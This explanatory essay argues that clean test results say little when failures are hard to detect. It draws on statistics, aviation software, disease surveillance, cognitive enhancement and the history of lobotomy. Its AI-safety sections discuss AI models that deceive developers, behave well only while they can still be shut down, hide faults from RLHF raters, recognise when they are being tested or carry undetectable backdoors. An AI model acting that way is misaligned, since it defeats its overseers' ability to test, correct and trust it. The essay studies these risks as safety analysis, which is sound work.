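# Why testing cannot certify the safety of systems whose failures are hard to observe

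## What a passed test shows, and when it shows little

In a safety test, people run a machine, give a treatment or question an AI model, and watch for failures. Regulators approve drugs, aviation authorities approve flight computers and AI companies release models partly because testers found no failures. Certifying a system means stating, based on such evidence, that it is free of a given kind of failure or that its failure rate is below a stated limit.

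How strongly a clean result supports a certificate depends on the number of trials and on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that testers would notice a failure if one occurred. For a bridge that collapses or a computer that crashes, d is close to 1 and testers can ignore it. For a silent failure, which gives no sign that the people checking would notice, d may be close to 0, and then even a long run of clean results can be very weak evidence of safety. Silent failures are plausible in the training of AI models and in treatments that act on the mind, where a patient whose judgement has suffered may be poorly placed to report it.

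### Finding faults and certifying their absence

Passing a test shows much less than failing one, which proves that a fault exists. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", a line programmers still quote.

His example was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so checking every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can only check a sample, which may miss whole classes of multiplication that matter in some special way. Yet the user needs every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to compute.

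Taken literally, the remark is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by testing them all. Dijkstra was really criticizing black-box testing, which looks only at a mechanism's inputs and outputs. He proposed looking inside the mechanism and reasoning from its structure instead. Two years later, in his Turing Award lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he advised programmers to develop a program and the proof of its correctness together.

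That way out is mostly unavailable for today's AI models. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, notes that testers of ordinary software have coverage criteria, which are rules for making sure that tests exercise every line or branch of the code, but that neural networks have nothing comparable. He also cites simulations in which AI driving systems that coped with difficult traffic could still fail in easier traffic. This undercuts the common practice of testing the worst case and assuming that the system will handle easier ones. Sifakis also claims that nobody can meaningfully analyse the inside of these systems. That seems too strong, since researchers do learn things from examining the activations inside models, but for large models they have nothing like the proofs that Dijkstra had in mind.

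So for most systems, a clean run of tests cannot prove that failures are absent, but it can put a statistical upper limit on how common they are.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value is the one for which

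(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials the limit is 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000. The approximation is good once n is above about 30. At n = 30, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

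Doctors know the rule mainly from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was growing rapidly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told them to calculate 3/n, where n is the number of operations, before taking reassurance from such results. Sixty operations without a complication show only that the complication rate is probably below 1 in 20.

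The rule gives an upper bound, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that 3/n is deliberately pessimistic, and that the pessimism compounds when several such figures are combined. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. Both objections are fair, but they concern cases where the rule overstates the danger, whereas overlooking d understates it.

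### When some failures go unnoticed

The derivation assumed that somebody notices every failure. Drop that assumption, and let each failure have a chance d of coming to light. A trial now produces a noticed failure with probability p × d, so pd takes the place of p in the equation. The clean run shows that pd is at most about 3/n, and therefore

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If doctors report no harm in a drug trial of 3,000 patients, and they would have noticed every harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If they would have noticed only one harm in a hundred, the limit is 3/(3,000 × 0.01), or 1 in 10. At that rate, the drug would have harmed about 300 patients in the trial. The doctors would notice three of those cases on average, with a 5% chance of noticing none.

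| Share of harms noticed (d) | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Patients harmed in the trial at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | every patient | 3,000 |
| None | no limit | any number |

In the fourth row, where only one harm in a thousand comes to light, a clean trial of 3,000 people is just about compatible with a drug that harms everyone who takes it. At d = 0 the formula is undefined, as it should be, because a trial of any size would provide no information about that harm.

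The clean result also does not reveal d. It limits only the product pd, so a rare harm that everybody notices produces the same blank record as a common harm that almost nobody notices. Evidence about d has to come from outside the trial. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for researchers who pool the results of many studies, the first question about a claim of zero events is how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and the number of patients comes after that.

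Epidemiologists routinely make this correction. They call d sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects. The protocol for the English COVID-19 survey, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, planned for 476 tests in each local area. If all 476 came back negative, the researchers would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. They assumed a sensitivity of 65%, slightly lower than the roughly 70% seen in clinics, because people would be swabbing themselves. (The formula above gives just under 1.0%. The protocol's figure fits a stricter convention, with 3.7 in place of 3.) If they had assumed a perfect test, the limit under the same convention would have been about 0.8%.

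The correction is more complicated when tests also raise false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on a tapeworm disease, gives the expected number of positive results in N samples as N[a + (b − a)p], where b is the sensitivity and a is the false-alarm rate. When a is zero, this reduces to Nbp, the same product as in the drug trial.

Researchers can measure d for an infection test by trying it on people known to have the disease and counting how many it finds. They can't do this for a harm nobody has thought of, because there are no known cases to try the test on. Testers can plant faults and count how many the checkers find, but that measures d only for faults like the planted ones.

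### A pass as evidence

Somebody who has to approve a system often wants to know the probability that this particular system is unsafe, now that it has passed. "Unsafe" needs a definition first, say a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest here in terms of odds:

odds of unsafe after a pass = odds before × (chance that an unsafe system passes ÷ chance that a safe system passes)

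The miss rate is the chance that an unsafe system passes the whole set of tests. If safe systems always pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by the miss rate.

If a system has a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 9. If the test has a miss rate of 50%, meaning that half of unsafe systems pass, then a pass cuts the odds to 1 to 18 and the chance to 5.3%. With a miss rate of 5%, a pass cuts the odds to 1 to 180 and the chance to 0.55%. The remaining risk differs by a factor of nearly ten, although the reported result is a pass in both cases. With a miss rate of 100%, the chance stays at 10%, however long the testing took.

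A test with enough trials can still have a high miss rate if the testers overlook failures. Suppose a system fails in 1% of trials, and testers run 300 trials and notice each failure with probability d. The chance that they notice no failures is (1 − 0.01d)^300. For the same 300 trials, that chance is 5% if the testers notice every failure and 50% if less attentive testers notice only 23% of them.

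Public health officials make this calculation when they want to declare a disease eliminated. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* estimates the probability that wild polio is absent from each region of Nigeria, given that surveillance has found none. That probability depends on how likely surveillance would have been to detect the virus if it had been circulating at a chosen level. Polio is hard to detect because most infections cause no symptoms. Certainty is unattainable in any case, because it would require a perfect test on every individual in the population, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes.

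Repeating a test can make up for a high miss rate if the misses are independent. If each round misses half of all unsafe systems, ten independent rounds together miss only 1 in 1,024. A system with a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance after passing all ten.

The misses are often not independent, and the reason is blind spots: kinds of failure that no test in the set can notice, however often the testers repeat it. Suppose that one unsafe system in five has a fault of that kind, and that each round catches half of the others. The miss rate after k rounds is then

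0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k

The chance that an unsafe system passes every round is 60% after one round, 22.5% after five and 20.1% after ten, and it never drops below 20%. The chance that the system is unsafe, which starts at 10%, therefore never falls below about 2.2%, however many rounds it passes. Testers can't learn how high the floor is from the test results, because a blind spot only produces more passes. In some cases, a blind spot can be proved to exist. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test of behaviour can distinguish certain tampered AI models from clean ones.

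Repeating tests is still useful because it drives the risk from failures they can detect towards zero, and for many products that is most of the risk. To reduce the risk that remains, testers need a different kind of test that can detect failures the others cannot.

### One failure in a billion hours

Testing is also limited when failures are very rare, even if d is 1 and every failure is a visible crash. The requirement engineers quote most often, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the figure as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems. But by the rule of three,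 with hours in place of trials, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

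Testing takes less time when a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can feed them in quickly. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the same target takes about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so this exception does not apply to them.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand and about a 9% chance of surviving the next ten thousand. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must first see a billion hours without failure. An observer who starts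 with strong beliefs can end with strong beliefs. In their example, an observer who requires a million hours but will test for only a thousand must already believe, before the test begins, that the program will meet the requirement, so the test adds almost nothing.

Evidence other than a passed test can also support the belief that a system is safe, but each kind has limits. A development method's good record is weak evidence. If ten projects out of ten have succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product or the world. Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total running time on test was 22 times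 the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Combining all these kinds of evidence raises the level of safety that engineers can support, but not by enough.

Engineers also try redundancy, in which three separate teams each write a version of a program and the system takes a vote among the outputs. If the versions failed independently, the calculated reliability would be very high. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give a plausible reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The experiment was about programs, but people write tests too, so separate teams of testers may well overlook the same failures.

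Readers drew different lessons from these papers. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers credited them with a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had said only that the ceiling depends on the system and the available evidence. Some defenders of existing practice had cited their argument as a reason to certify without numbers. Meanwhile, reliability requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for its predecessor at Sizewell B.

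The same article records a change that matters more for silent failures. Fast, cheap computers had made it possible to simulate enormous numbers of tests, so the number of trials, n, was no longer always the obstacle. Doubt had moved to the test oracle, the part of the set-up that judges whether each output is right, and d was still hard to improve. An AI developer who runs a million automatic tests overnight and has a second program mark the answers is in the same position.

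Field use can supply more trials than any laboratory could run. Sifakis puts the target for safety-critical tasks at around one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night could support that figure in about three and a half years, if nothing failed and nobody changed the software. But the public would be doing the testing during that time, and the calculation is valid only if somebody notices every failure.

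### Why people miss failures

There are at least five reasons why d can be low:

- Nobody asked the question that would have brought the failure to light.
- The effect is too small to see in any one individual, so that it shows only when somebody compares large groups.
- The affected system cannot report the failure, perhaps because the damage has reached the very faculty that would have to notice it.
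- The effect comes late, after the testers have stopped watching.
- Behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use, and the failure stays away for as long as the test lasts.

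## Proposals to enhance the human mind, and the argument that trial and error is not enough

Supporters of human enhancement want to use drugs, surgery, gene editing or electrical devices to raise healthy people's abilities above the normal range. Anyone who tries this on their own mind will have to judge the result with the mind they have just altered. One early writer on this problem was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American supporter of enhancement who later became known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

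### A brain whose parts fit together

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states a rule named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without reducing their chances of having children, it would probably have spread already. So a simple change that does make people much cleverer probably has a drawback.

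An evolutionary disadvantage means fewer descendants, which may not bother the person who has it. Yudkowsky's guide for would-be "neurohackers" proposed stimulating one emotion continuously, so that the brain would devote more neurons to the abilities that go with it. Other abilities would lose neurons, and he doubted that anyone could predict which. He thought the only way to find out was to try it, first on chimpanzees for a year and then on consenting children.

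He also believed he was a natural example of such a trade-off, good at analysing causes and bad at everyday planning. But he had trouble listing his weaknesses, and suspected the real ones were blind spots that only somebody else could identify.

By January 2009, when he wrote another essay on the subject, Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about trial and error. He argued that each part of the brain evolved to work alongside the other parts as they are, so changing one can disturb the rest. His example was Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small stretch of chromosome 7. They are extremely sociable and, as children, have little fear of strangers. They talk fluently but struggle with simple problems about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to the back of the cortex being smaller than usual while the frontal part is not, which gives frontal signals too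 much influence. Somebody who enlarged a healthy person's frontal cortex, hoping to continue the trend of human evolution, might upset the same balance. The example is only suggestive, because talking is what these children do best and practice could also explain their fluency.

The essay also argued that natural selection has tested human brains billions of times, but only in the conditions in which people have lived. A brain can tolerate the loss of a neuron, yet a slight chemical imbalance can make it psychotic. Each modification takes the brain further outside the range in which it is known to work, so a fifth change might fail even if the first four succeeded.

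Yudkowsky then imagined people who could copy their minds, test a change on a copy and go back to an earlier version if it went wrong. He thought even they would not be safe. Some kinds of madness might take time to appear, and a person whose goals shifted only a little with each change might not realize that they needed to go back.

This argument combines two separate claims, that changes to the brain often do harm and that the changed person is a poor judge of the harm. In the notation of the rule of three, the first means that p is high and the second that d is low. If only the first were true, trial and error would be unpleasant but would work, because people would see the failures and stop. If only the second were true, most enhancements would be harmless, though nobody could rely on the user's report to confirm this.

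### Why has evolution not done it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the first claim into a test for particular proposals. They suggest asking of any supposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", and call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. An enhancement that does not meet the challenge deserves extra suspicion, though meeting it does not rule out harm. They accept three kinds of answer.

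Circumstances may have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. If a drug gave people more mental energy and its only drawback was that they burned more calories, natural selection would have worked against that trade in the past, but people today would have a good reason to accept it. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about caffeine and the stimulant modafinil, which keep people awake. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so nobody knows what people who take these drugs are giving up.

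Evolution may also have been unable to produce the trait, or may not have had time. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, gives the example of a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%, which would need 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Most chemicals have never been subject to natural selection. Human bodies do not make penicillin, though it would have been useful.

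Finally, people may want something that evolution did not favour. Contraception is the clearest case. A drug that made people more compassionate might be another, because compassion towards enemies could have left our ancestors with fewer descendants and still be good for everyone else.

If nobody can think of an answer, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution, though a long record of successful use or good animal experiments can make up for the lack of one. They warn that the hidden drawback might appear after a long delay or be a subtle deterioration that people cannot easily detect or trace to its cause. They cite the "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered to have better memories. The mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain, which a test of memory alone would have missed.

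The challenge is useful for silent failures because it changes the estimated odds of harm before testing begins, without anyone having to notice a failure. As an invented example, suppose that a drug which meets the challenge has a 10% chance of being harmful, and one which does not has a 50% chance. If both pass a trial that misses half of all harmful drugs, the chances fall to about 5% and 33%. The same clean trial should therefore reassure people less about the second drug.

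The philosophers Powell and Buchanan objected that the challenge wrongly assumes evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the challenge is meant to look for the places where evolution fell short, and that someone who overrates evolution will mainly raise false alarms. That seems right, although false alarms can also do harm, since people may give up treatments that would have helped them.

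### Do such changes often do harm?

There is little direct evidence, partly because few people have looked for it. *A Taxonomy of Harms Inherent in Cognitive Enhancement* (2017), a review of drugs and brain stimulation, notes that experimenters rarely test abilities other than the one they hope to improve. The few who do have found trade-offs. In one set of experiments, electrical stimulation improved either learning or automaticity (the ability to use what was learned without effort) and impaired the other. Some memory researchers have also placed electrodes in the same positions that others use to lift mood, so a memory enhancer might also change mood.

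The same review mentions only one reported seizure after direct-current stimulation of the brain. Seizures are hard to overlook, so this is reassuring about that risk. A short list of mental side effects would be much less reassuring, because hardly anyone has tried to list them. Some researchers go further and say that every enhancement must cause a loss elsewhere, but *A Taxonomy of Harms Inherent in Cognitive Enhancement* describes the evidence for this as rather scant.

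Another reply to Yudkowsky is that living things are robust. People can adapt remarkably well after serious brain injuries, and a brain that changed slowly might adapt to an enhancement too. But robustness can also hide harm from testers, because a person whose brain is compensating for damage may score normally until it has no spare capacity left.

The first claim therefore holds in a modest form. A proposed improvement deserves suspicion if there is no explanation for why evolution didn't already produce it, but it won't necessarily have a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky said in 1996 that his law was not absolute, and compared it to Murphy's law, which engineers keep in mind without believing that everything always goes wrong.

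### Can the changed person tell?

Yudkowsky offered the second claim as a prediction and said he had observed none of it. An obvious objection is that values drift in ordinary life too. People at fifty want different things from what they wanted at twenty, and most are content with the change, so it is unclear why drift would be worse if an enhancement caused it.

People would be content after good and bad changes alike. Somebody who lost all empathy, or most of their intelligence, might not miss it. If people would approve of the change whether or not it had harmed them, their approval is no evidence that it was harmless, and a test that relied on it would miss every harmful change.

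A more effective reply is that friends, doctors and researchers, whose own minds have not been altered, can judge the effects. Researchers can also compare treated people with untreated ones. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that somebody else might find his blind spots. The second claim is therefore a serious objection to trials that rely on users' self-reports, but a much weaker one to trials with outside observers. Drugs have changed some patients' judgement of themselves, so the danger is real, but doctors could discover this only because someone other than the patient was checking.

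Outside observers may also miss a change that is small, slow or private, and they need an unaffected group for comparison. A treatment that made a whole population slightly worse at reasoning would affect the observers too.

Yudkowsky now favours enhancement despite these dangers. tsvibt (2025) reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that Yudkowsky sees it as a way, perhaps the main one, to avoid extinction by AI, because much cleverer people might work out how to make AI safe. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, also presents it as an option. The main change is in the alternative to enhancement. In 2009 he compared enhanced humans with a cleanly designed AI that could prove its own upgrades correct, but today's developers are building AI that nobody understands nearly that well.

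tsvibt defends enhancement with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. This is a reasonable argument about intelligence, but it assumes an intervention that changes only intelligence. Whether a particular drug or gene edit would do that is the very thing in dispute.

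### When engineers cannot see what went wrong

The same worry applies beyond the brain. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this loop works for AI, humanity will probably survive, because people mostly fix the problems they can see. He concludes that researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where the loop fails. Two of these cases were already well known. AI might suddenly become far more capable, leaving no time for a second attempt, or it might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are more likely than these two.

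One reason trial and error can fail is that people hide problems. In his example, a software executive worried about errors pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on the dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the software now fails silently. If messages drop from 100 a day to 10, the executive can't tell whether the software fails 10 times a day or still fails 100 times and reports only 10 of them.

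Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This removes faults that the raters notice but also favours those they tend to overlook, and it can do so even if the model is too simple to deceive anyone on purpose.

Another failure is that nobody asks the right question. In one example, someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works as promised, and the plans spread around the world. Then people discover that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the model would have revealed this danger, but more tests of the generator would have shown only that it generates power. Many engineers would ask early on whether a nuclear device could become a weapon, so the argument is more convincing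 for dangers that nobody would think to check for.

Wentworth uses an analogy to address whether an AI model could suggest the questions. A medieval lord's enemy is mixing gunpowder, which looks to the lord like a peculiar ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and could find out only by following a procedure he doesn't understand, which might blow him up. People who hire experts in a field they don't know have a milder version of this problem.

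Feedback can also take decades, as it did with leaded petrol, and some goals are hard to measure. Wentworth borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her.

Companies often hide problems from themselves and humanity has survived, so the argument may seem too strong. Wentworth replies that it was hard to kill everybody with twentieth-century technology. This explains why hidden problems have not caused extinction, but it is also a concession that people usually recover from such problems, often after a disaster exposes them.

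### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes the blog Cold Takes, described this difficulty for AI in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He would like AI safety to resemble car safety. A test crash predicts a real crash fairly well, steering faults usually show up on quiet roads, and if testing misses a fault, the maker can recall the cars after a handful of accidents. He gives four reasons why AI may be different.

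The Lance Armstrong problem takes its name from the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while concealing his use of banned drugs. Suppose developers see early signs of deception in an AI model, change its training and then find fewer cases. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when it would be caught. The last of these would still have some value if audits were frequent enough.

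An AI model might behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't, much as King Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Testers could measure a car's emissions on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI model a real chance to seize power and see what it does.

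Karnofsky's lab mice problem was that the AI models of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine only in mice. This problem has dated more than the rest, because researchers can now study existing models that deceive and that recognise when they are being tested. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary and mainly feared that little time would be left once it had passed.

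The first contact problem concerns AI far more capable than people. Methods that worked on AI of roughly human ability might fail on it, possibly without any sign. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about the brain, that a record of success covers only the range of conditions that produced it.

### Can hidden problems be made visible?

One objection to Wentworth is that he divides possibilities into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails, when most real cases lie somewhere between. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. Whether it helps overall depends on how much it does of each, and on how good the result has to be. Wentworth replies that he thinks the middle cases are rare. In his view, AI companies will fix the easily noticed problems anyway, for commercial reasons, and a little more work of the same kind is unlikely to change the outcome.

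His critics have the stronger argument. Detection is a matter of degree, and every improvement in it makes a clean record stronger evidence of safety. Even if partly detectable failures are rare, extra effort may matter most for them.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) addresses the other half of the argument, that people cannot fix problems they cannot see. It describes an AI system about as capable as a team of a thousand brilliant people, imperfectly trained to accept correction. Its makers can read its reasoning, examine its internal activity and set traps for it. The essay presents the project as reckless and likely to fail, and disputes only Wentworth's certainty that it must fail. It puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the makers want. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding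 all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. They are probably not independent, since a team careful enough to catch deception would probably also notice a jump in ability. But the chance of avoiding all three cannot exceed 30%, because the risk from confusion alone is 70%.

The essay's main argument is that imperfect tests still provide evidence. For example, a teacher who rewards a student for solving equations may worry that the student is cheating. The teacher can look for hidden devices, set harder problems, leave the room or ask for an essay on the principles of algebra. No single test proves understanding, but each pass makes cheating less likely. Behaviour can reveal aims as well as skills. If a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, it probably wants to stop the sound.

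An obvious difference is that the beaver doesn't know that anyone is testing it. A further reply, apparently from Wentworth, is that people who measure a stand-in for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related. They are then no more likely to revise their opinion in the right direction than in the wrong one, and would do better to ignore the measurement. He allows that some fields don't have this problem, for example those where enough customers can recognize a bad product.

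That is too strong as a general rule. An infection test also measures a stand-in, and it is useful because researchers have checked it against known cases. The advice to ignore the measurement makes more sense when there are no known cases, or when what is being measured can adapt to the test. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, the makers have many ways to look for misbehaviour, but they would still need to show that those methods can find it when it is there.

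## Frontal lobe surgery: patients who passed the tests

Between the late 1930s and the mid-1950s, surgeons in Britain and the United States cut into the frontal lobes of more than 20,000 people, hoping to relieve severe mental illness. The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead and help people plan, restrain themselves and care how things turn out. Damage there can ruin a person's judgement while leaving almost untouched their vocabulary, arithmetic and memory, the abilities psychologists then knew how to measure.

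### Moniz's first twenty patients

The operation began with Egas Moniz, a Portuguese neurologist already well known for a method of X-raying the brain's blood vessels. He believed that morbid ideas persisted because circuits of nerve cells had become fixed, and that cutting the fibres in the frontal lobes would free the patient of them. Between November 1935 and February 1936, he and the surgeon Pedro Almeida Lima operated on 20 people. At first they destroyed the fibres with alcohol injections, and later they cut them with a wire loop. Moniz called the operation leucotomy, and the American version became known as lobotomy.

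Moniz reported that about a third of the patients had improved greatly, a third had improved slightly and a third had not changed. Nobody had died. His report included photographs of some patients before and after surgery. *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz* (Kotowicz, 2005) describes how little observation lay behind these results. The patients came from a nearby asylum and usually had the operation on the day they arrived. Just over half went back within about nine days, and Moniz took no part in any follow-up.

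In 1937 Moniz concluded that leucotomy was "a simple operation, always safe" (quoted in Jansson, *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize*). Mustroph, Cosgrove and Williams (2022) point out in *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* that the 1937 paper mentioned no adverse events. His claim went well beyond the evidence even for deaths, which nobody overlooks. Twenty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 14%. At the 4% rate that a British survey later found, a surgeon would have a 44% chance of completing 20 operations without a death. A week or so in a neurological clinic could reveal very little about changes in personality.

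José de Matos Sobral Cid, the professor of psychiatry in Lisbon, saw the patients for longer because he ran the asylum that had sent them and took them back. He found them "diminished", refused to send any more, and in 1936 travelled to a meeting in Paris to criticise the operation. Moniz attributed Sobral Cid's opposition to jealousy. Twelve years later Moniz's former assistant Diogo Furtado traced the second group of patients and found relapses, epileptic seizures and a high rate of early deaths. Moniz said he learned of these findings only when Furtado presented them.

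Moniz still received half of the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine. According to Kotowicz, the recommendation of two Swedish experts, Herbert Olivecrona and Gösta Rylander, was decisive. Rylander knew about the personality changes. A year earlier, he had quoted a mother saying of her daughter after surgery, "She is with me in body but her soul is in some way lost."

### Counting the patients who went home

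Surgeons in England and Wales carried out more than 10,000 of these operations between 1942 and 1954. According to Jansson, a survey that followed up 9,284 of the patients found that 41% had recovered or greatly improved, 28% had improved slightly, 25% had not changed, 2% were worse and 4% had died. (Mustroph and colleagues put the deaths in the same survey at 6%.) The survey gave each patient a single overall grade, so a patient who had stopped hearing voices but had also stopped caring about her children could count as greatly improved.

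The psychiatrist L. C. Kolb argued in 1949 that such grades were unreliable because words like "improved" were vague, subjective and often second-hand. He would accept only detailed case reports or a record of whether the patient had left hospital. Hare followed this advice in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (1952), which covered patients of the Bristol mental hospitals. A year after surgery, about 30% were living outside hospital, 35% had improved but were still inside, 31% had not changed and 3.5% had died.

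Discharge is easy to verify, but it is a poor measure of what an operation does to a mind. It depends on whether a family will take the patient back and whether the ward can cope with a difficult patient. Hare thought that discharge rates probably had more to do with diagnostic fashion and staff enthusiasm than with the value of special treatments. He also thought it was probably too late for a controlled trial. He still concluded that the operation was, on the whole, of value.

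The same weakness affects a much larger American study. *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956* followed 3,000 patients and found that, five to ten years after prefrontal lobotomy, about 70% of those with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those with neuroses were functioning outside hospital. The proportion functioning outside hospital was twice as high among private patients as among state hospital patients. Differences in how ill they were may explain part of that gap, but so, probably, do money and relatives willing to help.

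The discharges still mattered, because before 1952 doctors had no effective drug for schizophrenia, and many of these patients would otherwise have spent their lives on locked wards. Jansson, a psychiatrist who sat in the Nobel Assembly for two decades, sees no cause for indignation at what doctors did in the 1940s. But whether the surgery was worth doing depends on what the patients lost, which the discharge figures don't measure.

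### An IQ that rose after surgery

Psychologists who looked for the loss with intelligence tests mostly failed to find it. Between 1937 and 1939, Donald Hebb tested patients of Wilder Penfield, a Montreal surgeon who removed brain tissue to stop epileptic seizures. One of them, K.M., was a 27-year-old man who lost a large part of both frontal lobes. He took a battery of tests before the operation and again at intervals up to 16 months afterwards. His IQ rose from 83 to 94, and his score on a second intelligence test rose from 63 to 75 (Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*).

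Practice and relief from epilepsy may each account for part of the rise. Hebb and Penfield wrote in 1940 that finding the effect on intelligence would require looking beyond clinical observation and the tests then available, and they did not conclude that people can do without their frontal lobes. They suggested studying how patients learn in social situations, adapt to drastic changes in their surroundings, show initiative and organize their own affairs.

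They also wrote of an impairment that "we believe must exist". A normal score could not settle whether it did, because they would expect one both if K.M. had lost nothing and if he had lost something the tests could not detect. But they had good reason to suspect the tests. Another of Penfield's patients, R.M., had lost his right temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. He scored far above average on tests that used language, below average on several that did not, and failed one of those completely. Hebb remarked that without the other tests, R.M.'s conversation and IQ might have convinced anyone that his intelligence was unimpaired.

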